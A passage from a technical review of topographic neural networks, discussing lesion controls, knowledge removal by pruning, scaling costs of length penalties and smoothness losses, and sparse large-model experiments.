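In the spatial models, the researchers should switch off a contiguous patch of units and compare the result with switching off patches of the same size elsewhere on the sheet, and with switching off the same number of random units. In both sets of models, they should also switch off the same number of units chosen individually for their effect on the target ability. If this works better than switching off a patch, selecting units by their location is convenient but less precise.

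Researchers who study other networks already use some of these controls. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) sets all the weights into and out of a cluster to zero, then compares the damage with the damage from removing random clusters. It also checks whether the damage is much greater for some classes than for others. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) includes random lesions and spreads its targeted lesions proportionally across layers, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. A spatial patch is often confined to a few layers, so the random lesions it is compared with should be in those same layers.

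Suppose cutting out a chemistry patch lowers accuracy from 80% to 30% on chemistry and from 80% to 74% on other subjects, while random cuts of the same size lower accuracy by 5 points on every subject. Cutting the patch then does 45 points of extra damage to chemistry and 1 point to the rest. That would be an excellent result on its own, but if cutting individually chosen units from an ordinary model did the same extra damage, the spatial loss would have contributed only the layout.

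The last step is to retrain the model after the cut. A model can fail every chemistry question because it has lost its knowledge of chemistry, or because it has lost the units that carry that knowledge from earlier layers to the output. In the second case, a little training could build a new route to the remaining knowledge. A useful check is to retrain on half of the chemistry facts and test on the other half. If the model also recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, the cut did not remove them.

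Retraining after removal is an especially important test for smooth networks. Their neighbouring units are similar by design, so units just outside the cut might need only small changes to take over. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) shows how to make the test fair by putting every removal method, and a model with nothing removed, through the same relearning stage. None of the experiments on Topo-Omni, All-TNN or the vision transformers included retraining after removal.

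### Removing knowledge

No published study appears to have used spatial clusters to remove a language model's knowledge of a subject. The closest experiments suppressed visual categories or switched off parts of image classifiers, and an image classifier's answer about a face is very different from a language model's knowledge of chemistry.

Researchers have also removed abilities from ordinary language models without any map. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) removes an unwanted ability, in this case coding, by pruning neurons that matter more for it than for the rest of the model's work. The method worked less well on smaller models and on Pythia, a family of models trained without dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The paper suggests that dropout may make abilities easier to separate. It did not test how quickly retraining would restore a removed ability, because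 retraining large models is expensive. The effect of such pruning on a model's overall abilities remains unknown, according to *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025).

Sparsity seems to help here too. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) found that pruning a network's weights before removing the influence of certain training data brought the network closer to one retrained from scratch without those data. However, *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) points out that such results don't establish when pruning can spare the functions a model should keep.

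A map might still help researchers remove more of an ability than a list of neurons would. *Dissecting Language Models* works only when a dataset neatly captures the unwanted ability, and no set of chemistry questions covers all of chemistry. If related units sit together, a researcher could use the available questions to locate a patch, then also remove nearby units that those questions missed. One could test this by locating the patch with questions about acids and metals, removing all of it, and then asking the model about polymers. If the model did worse on polymers than after losing the same number of individually chosen units, and no worse on cooking, the positions would have added information beyond what the questions provided.

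## Network size, computing cost and lost accuracy

Researchers can test whether removing a patch of units removes a model's ability to answer questions about polymers only if the model can answer some chemistry questions to begin with. No network trained with a length penalty is nearly capable enough. A smoothness loss has worked on a capable model with three billion parameters, but it can organize a sheet of units without shortening any wiring, so this result is not evidence that a length penalty would also work at that size.

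### The largest networks

These are the largest known examples for penalties on connection length:

| Penalty | Network | Task and data | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted L1 with swaps (BIMT) | 400 recurrent units, 160,000 weights among them | 20 short cognitive tasks | Varies with penalty strength; 0.5 points for handwritten digits in the BIMT preprint |
| Squared length (interactive topographic network) | 6,144 units in three areas | 300 categories of faces, objects and scenes | About 0.4% in relative terms when the penalty rose tenfold |
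| Weight × distance × communicability (seRNN) | 312 units, about 97,000 weights | Three short decision and memory tasks | None compared with L1 |

The interactive topographic network is the largest of these networks, with about 12.6 million connections within areas if every unit connects to every other unit in its area. But the classifier that supplies its input has no length penalty.

Smoothness losses have gone much further:

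| Loss | Network | Training data | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar responses, added to a pretrained model (Topo-Omni) | 3 billion parameters | 4,364 videos | None measurable |
| Similar responses, from scratch (TopoLM) | Roughly 130 million parameters | 10 billion tokens of web text | Perplexity 11.5% higher |
| Similar weights, from scratch (NanoGPT with TopoLoss) | 125 million parameters | 10 billion tokens of web text | Little on BLiMP |

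Topo-Omni scored 43.78% on OmniBench, which tests whether a model can combine pictures, sound and text. Its twin without the smoothness loss scored 43.70% and the original model 43.35%, and neither difference was significant. One reason may be that the training required little change. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* explains that the conversion between the model and the sheet initially left the signals almost unchanged, and that the training targets were the original model's own descriptions. TopoLM, which had to learn language and arrange its units at the same time, did lose accuracy. Adding a smoothness loss to a pretrained model evidently need not reduce its accuracy much, but a model of the same size might still be less accurate if it had to learn from scratch with one.

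Even Topo-Omni is small by the standards of 2026. The largest model in Han and colleagues' study of specialized neurons has 123 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as Topo-Omni. That is almost 10,000 times the number of connections within the areas of the interactive topographic network and about 770,000 times the number of recurrent weights in the BIMT network. The leading closed models may be larger still, but their developers generally don't disclose parameter counts.

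### How the calculations grow

Suppose each unit in a layer of n units receives a connection from every unit in another layer of n units, so there are n² weights between the layers. The table shows how much computation each method needs for one such layer.

| Calculation | 100 units | 1,000 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted L1: multiplications | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
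| Swapping: swaps to check | 2,970 | 29,970 | 299,970 |
| Swapping: connection lengths to compare | 1.2 million | 120 million | 12 billion |
| Communicability: multiplications in one matrix product | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| Response similarity: all pairs | 4,950 | 499,500 | 50 million |
| Response similarity: pairs in five small squares | 4,950 | 36,300 | 36,300 |

The length-weighted L1 penalty needs one multiplication per weight. Training on a single example takes about three per weight, one to compute the network's output and two to work out the adjustments. With the 600 examples per step that Erb and colleagues used, the penalty would add less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. The distances needn't take up much memory either, because a program can calculate each one from the units' coordinates instead of storing all 100 million.

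Liu and colleagues say the computation needed for swapping is O(nkL), meaning that it grows in proportion to the number of units per layer (n), the number of important units the program tries to move in each layer (k), and the number of layers (L). This formula counts the swaps to check. Each check involves all 4n incoming and outgoing connections of two units, so the arithmetic for a layer is closer to 4n²k. The table uses their usual k of 30.

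The program makes swaps only once every 200 steps, so twelve billion comparisons average out to 0.6 per weight per step, which is less work than the length penalty. A fixed k of 30 would probably be too low for a layer of 10,000 units. Raising it to 3,000 would increase the average to 60 comparisons per weight per step, about as much computation as training on 20 more examples per step. Swapping did slow down Nainani's small networks and increase their memory use, but this may be due more to checking swaps one after another than to the amount of arithmetic.

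Communicability is a more serious problem because the matrix exponential takes several matrix multiplications, each with about n³ steps for n units. For a layer of 10,000 units, one multiplication takes as much computation as training the layer on about 3,300 examples. Indirect routes can also pass through several layers, so a deep network would have to be treated as a single graph. With 32 layers of 10,000 units, a full matrix multiplication would take about 33,000 times as long as for one layer, although a program could avoid much of this work by skipping pairs of layers with no direct connections.

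There may be a cheaper way, because the seRNN penalty needs only a total over all pairs. If M is the table of weights times distances and E is the matrix exponential, then

Σ M × E = average of (Mv) · (Ev)

where the sum multiplies matching entries of the two tables, and v is a random list of 1s and −1s. A program can approximate Ev by multiplying the table of normalized weights by v, then by the result, and so on, which takes about n² steps each time. A few random lists would give a noisy estimate of the penalty. The published seRNNs were small enough to do without this.

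Comparing the responses of every pair of units in a layer of n units takes computation that grows as n². To limit this computation, Topo-Omni compares units only within 100 randomly placed neighbourhoods at each step. The last row of the table uses TopoLM's five squares of 11 × 11 units, except for the layer of 100 units, which is smaller than one square. With five squares, the computation no longer grows with the layer, but training visits each part of a larger sheet less often. Five squares cover at most 77% of TopoLM's 784-unit sheets, and would cover at most 6% of a sheet with 10,000 units.

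Each layer in Topo-Omni also converts its signals to the sheet and back. Calculating the reverse conversion takes about n³ steps, which sampling doesn't reduce. TopoLoss compares weights instead of responses, so it avoids both this calculation and the one that sampling does reduce. Deb and colleagues report an overhead of only 1–2% in preliminary tests and expect no difficulty with larger models, though they haven't trained any.

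### Choosing the penalty strength

A penalty strength that works in a small network can't simply be reused in a large one, because the L1 penalty grows with layer size. At the start of training, a typical weight in a layer of n units is about 1/√n. A layer of 100 units has 10,000 weights of about 0.1, so its L1 penalty is about 1,000. A layer of 10,000 units has 100 million weights of about 0.01, so its L1 penalty is about a million.

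Neither dividing λ by 1,000 nor leaving it unchanged keeps the balance between accuracy and wiring that worked in the small network. Dividing it would make the two totals equal, but the push on each weight would be 1,000 times weaker while the weights are only ten times smaller, so far fewer of them might reach zero. If λ is unchanged, the same push removes each weight sooner because the weight is ten times smaller.

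Distances also grow with network size. If neighbours stay 1 apart, a sheet of 10,000 units is ten times as wide as a sheet of 100, and its average connection is about ten times as long. Dividing distances by their mean, as Mészáros and colleagues did, would correct for this, but it wouldn't determine which λ to use.

Researchers therefore have to try several penalty strengths. This is easy with BIMT networks, which train in minutes on a laptop, but expensive with large models, because each attempt requires another training run. Smoothness losses also require this trial and error, and Deb and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the strength of TopoLoss interacts with performance and the complexity of the data.

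The number of separate abilities may matter too. Qian and colleagues found an exponential need for data with their noise-based penalty. Nobody has shown whether length penalties have the same problem, and the tasks in the table above are too small to reveal it.

### Communication between distant units

A length penalty makes it harder for units on distant parts of the sheet to exchange information, for instance when a chemistry question also requires arithmetic and the two abilities are on opposite sides. It doesn't make it harder for a transformer to relate words that are far apart in a text, because the same weights process every token.

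On a sheet of 100 × 100 units with connections no longer than 10, a signal needs at least 14 steps to get from corner to corner. Each step takes time in a recurrent network and uses up a layer in a transformer. Unlike a fixed limit, a penalty allows a long connection if it is useful enough. But a model with many abilities might need many such connections, and the penalty would then have to be so weak that little grouping remained.

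Binhuraib and colleagues got a 16-layer language model to work with local connections at the end of each attention layer, but signals could still cross the sheet of units in other parts of the model.

BIMT would not penalize a signal for skipping layers, because the residual connections that carry it have no weights to penalize. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured which parts of GPT-2 write signals that other parts read. The attention heads in the first layer had unusually weak links to the heads of the next seven layers, but strong links to those of the last two. A penalty on the distance between layers would have to consider each pair of neurons in different layers, about 620 million pairs in GPT-2 and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

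### Scattered weights on ordinary chips

Removing scattered connections from a network, which sets their weights to zero, does little to speed it up on the chips that train large models, because those chips get their speed from multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in a matrix with a billion weights, only a million multiplications are useful, but a chip that treats it as an ordinary matrix performs all billion.

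In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on computer code and kept only the largest weights in each matrix, as few as one in 1,000. Their method doesn't give units positions in space, so it tests sparsity without distance. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing text with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 parts and 9 connections. Switching off a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

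These models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. This was partly because of the chips, but many units also stopped responding during training, and the training program calculated adjustments for all the weights, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues think scattered sparsity is unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary networks, and they rule out training the most capable models this way. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, describes both problems as unsolved.

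A length penalty might save more computation than plain sparsity, because it can gather the remaining weights into blocks and let the chip skip the empty ones. For example, two layers of 10,000 units might keep a tenth of the connections between them. If those connections are scattered at random, every block of 100 × 100 weights will almost certainly contain some, so the chip can't skip any. If each unit instead connects only to the 1,000 nearest units in the other layer, the chip can skip about 89% of the blocks. The benefit shrinks if long connections survive, since a single one can force the chip to process a block of 10,000 weights. Measuring how many blocks a BIMT network leaves empty would be easy and would show whether penalizing length has a practical advantage over plain sparsity.

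### Possible savings

Spatial networks may also save memory. Erb and colleagues' position-trained network stores about 1/150 as many numbers as an ordinary network of the same width, but it has just as many connections, so it saves no multiplications unless some are removed. When the researchers deleted 95% of each network's connections after training, the position-trained network was more accurate. When they deleted connections during training instead, the ordinary network remained more accurate.

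The compression that worked on TopoLoss language models failed completely in convolutional networks, where accuracy fell to zero.

Neuromorphic chips could benefit more from short wiring. They imitate neurons by sending brief pulses between many small processors, each with its own memory. A missing connection therefore requires no work, and a short one can stay within a processor. Erb and colleagues tested a pulse-based version of their network on handwritten digits. It scored 92.2%, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary pulse-based network with about as many parameters and 95.3% for one of the same width. These tests were software simulations, so they did not measure energy or speed. Any savings would also depend on whether the units' positions in training matched their positions on the chip.

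### Attempts with billions of parameters

In their 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning large language models with BIMT could make them more interpretable. No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried this, or to have used any length penalty to train a model with more than a billion parameters. No failures have been reported either, though some unsuccessful attempts may have gone unpublished.

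The closest large experiment, in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks* (Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, 2025), used distance only to choose the initial connections. Units started out connected mainly to nearby units in the previous layer, with an adjustable amount of randomness. During training, the program repeatedly removed weak connections and added new ones between units already linked by many indirect routes. The table shows the perplexity of three language models that kept 30% of their connections.

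| Model size | All connections | 30% of connections |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 26.56 | 28.12 |
| 130 million parameters | 19.27 | 20.10 |
| 1 billion parameters | 14.62 | 14.53 |

The accuracy lost to sparsity fell from 6% to 4% and then to zero as the models grew. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that moderate sparsity need not reduce a larger model's accuracy. It is much weaker evidence about wiring, because the rule for adding connections ignores distance and the final network may no longer be local. Computing time also limited the experiment. An earlier version of the method was too slow to run on the largest model, and even the new one takes about n³ steps to choose connections.

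Other researchers have tried to make language models modular without giving neurons positions in space. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) cites BIMT as a project with the same goal, but its model keeps information in separate channels and restricts how they mix. In a model with 29 million parameters, fully independent channels reduced performance by 8%, and a looser restriction reduced it by 2.5%. The paper also leaves models with billions of parameters to future work.

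Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, have reached 32 billion parameters by sorting groups of weights according to how training tries to change them. If several subjects push a group in similar directions, it goes mainly to a shared module. If one subject pushes it much harder than the others do, and in a different direction, it goes mainly to that subject's module. The score for a subject's module is

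its share of the total push − its average similarity to the other subjects' pushes

Suppose chemistry pushes a group of weights with strength 8, while law and cooking each push with strength 1, all in unrelated directions. The score for chemistry is 8/10 − 0 = 0.8. If all three push equally hard and their directions have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 1/3 − 0.9 = −0.57, and the shared module is the better choice. Meng and colleagues report identifiable modules and competitive results on real text. Their method needs training data with subject labels, which BIMT does not, but it shows that researchers can test ways of encouraging modules at a larger scale than they have tested length penalties.

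Researchers could first test a length penalty on a pretrained model, which would avoid training a large one from scratch. They could reorder the hidden units in its feed-forward layers to shorten the wiring without changing its answers. They could then fine-tune it with a slowly increasing length penalty, using the original model's answers as targets, as Topo-Omni's designers did. Comparing it with a second copy, fine-tuned with a plain L1 penalty until it had the same number of connections, would show how much of any change came from penalizing distance.
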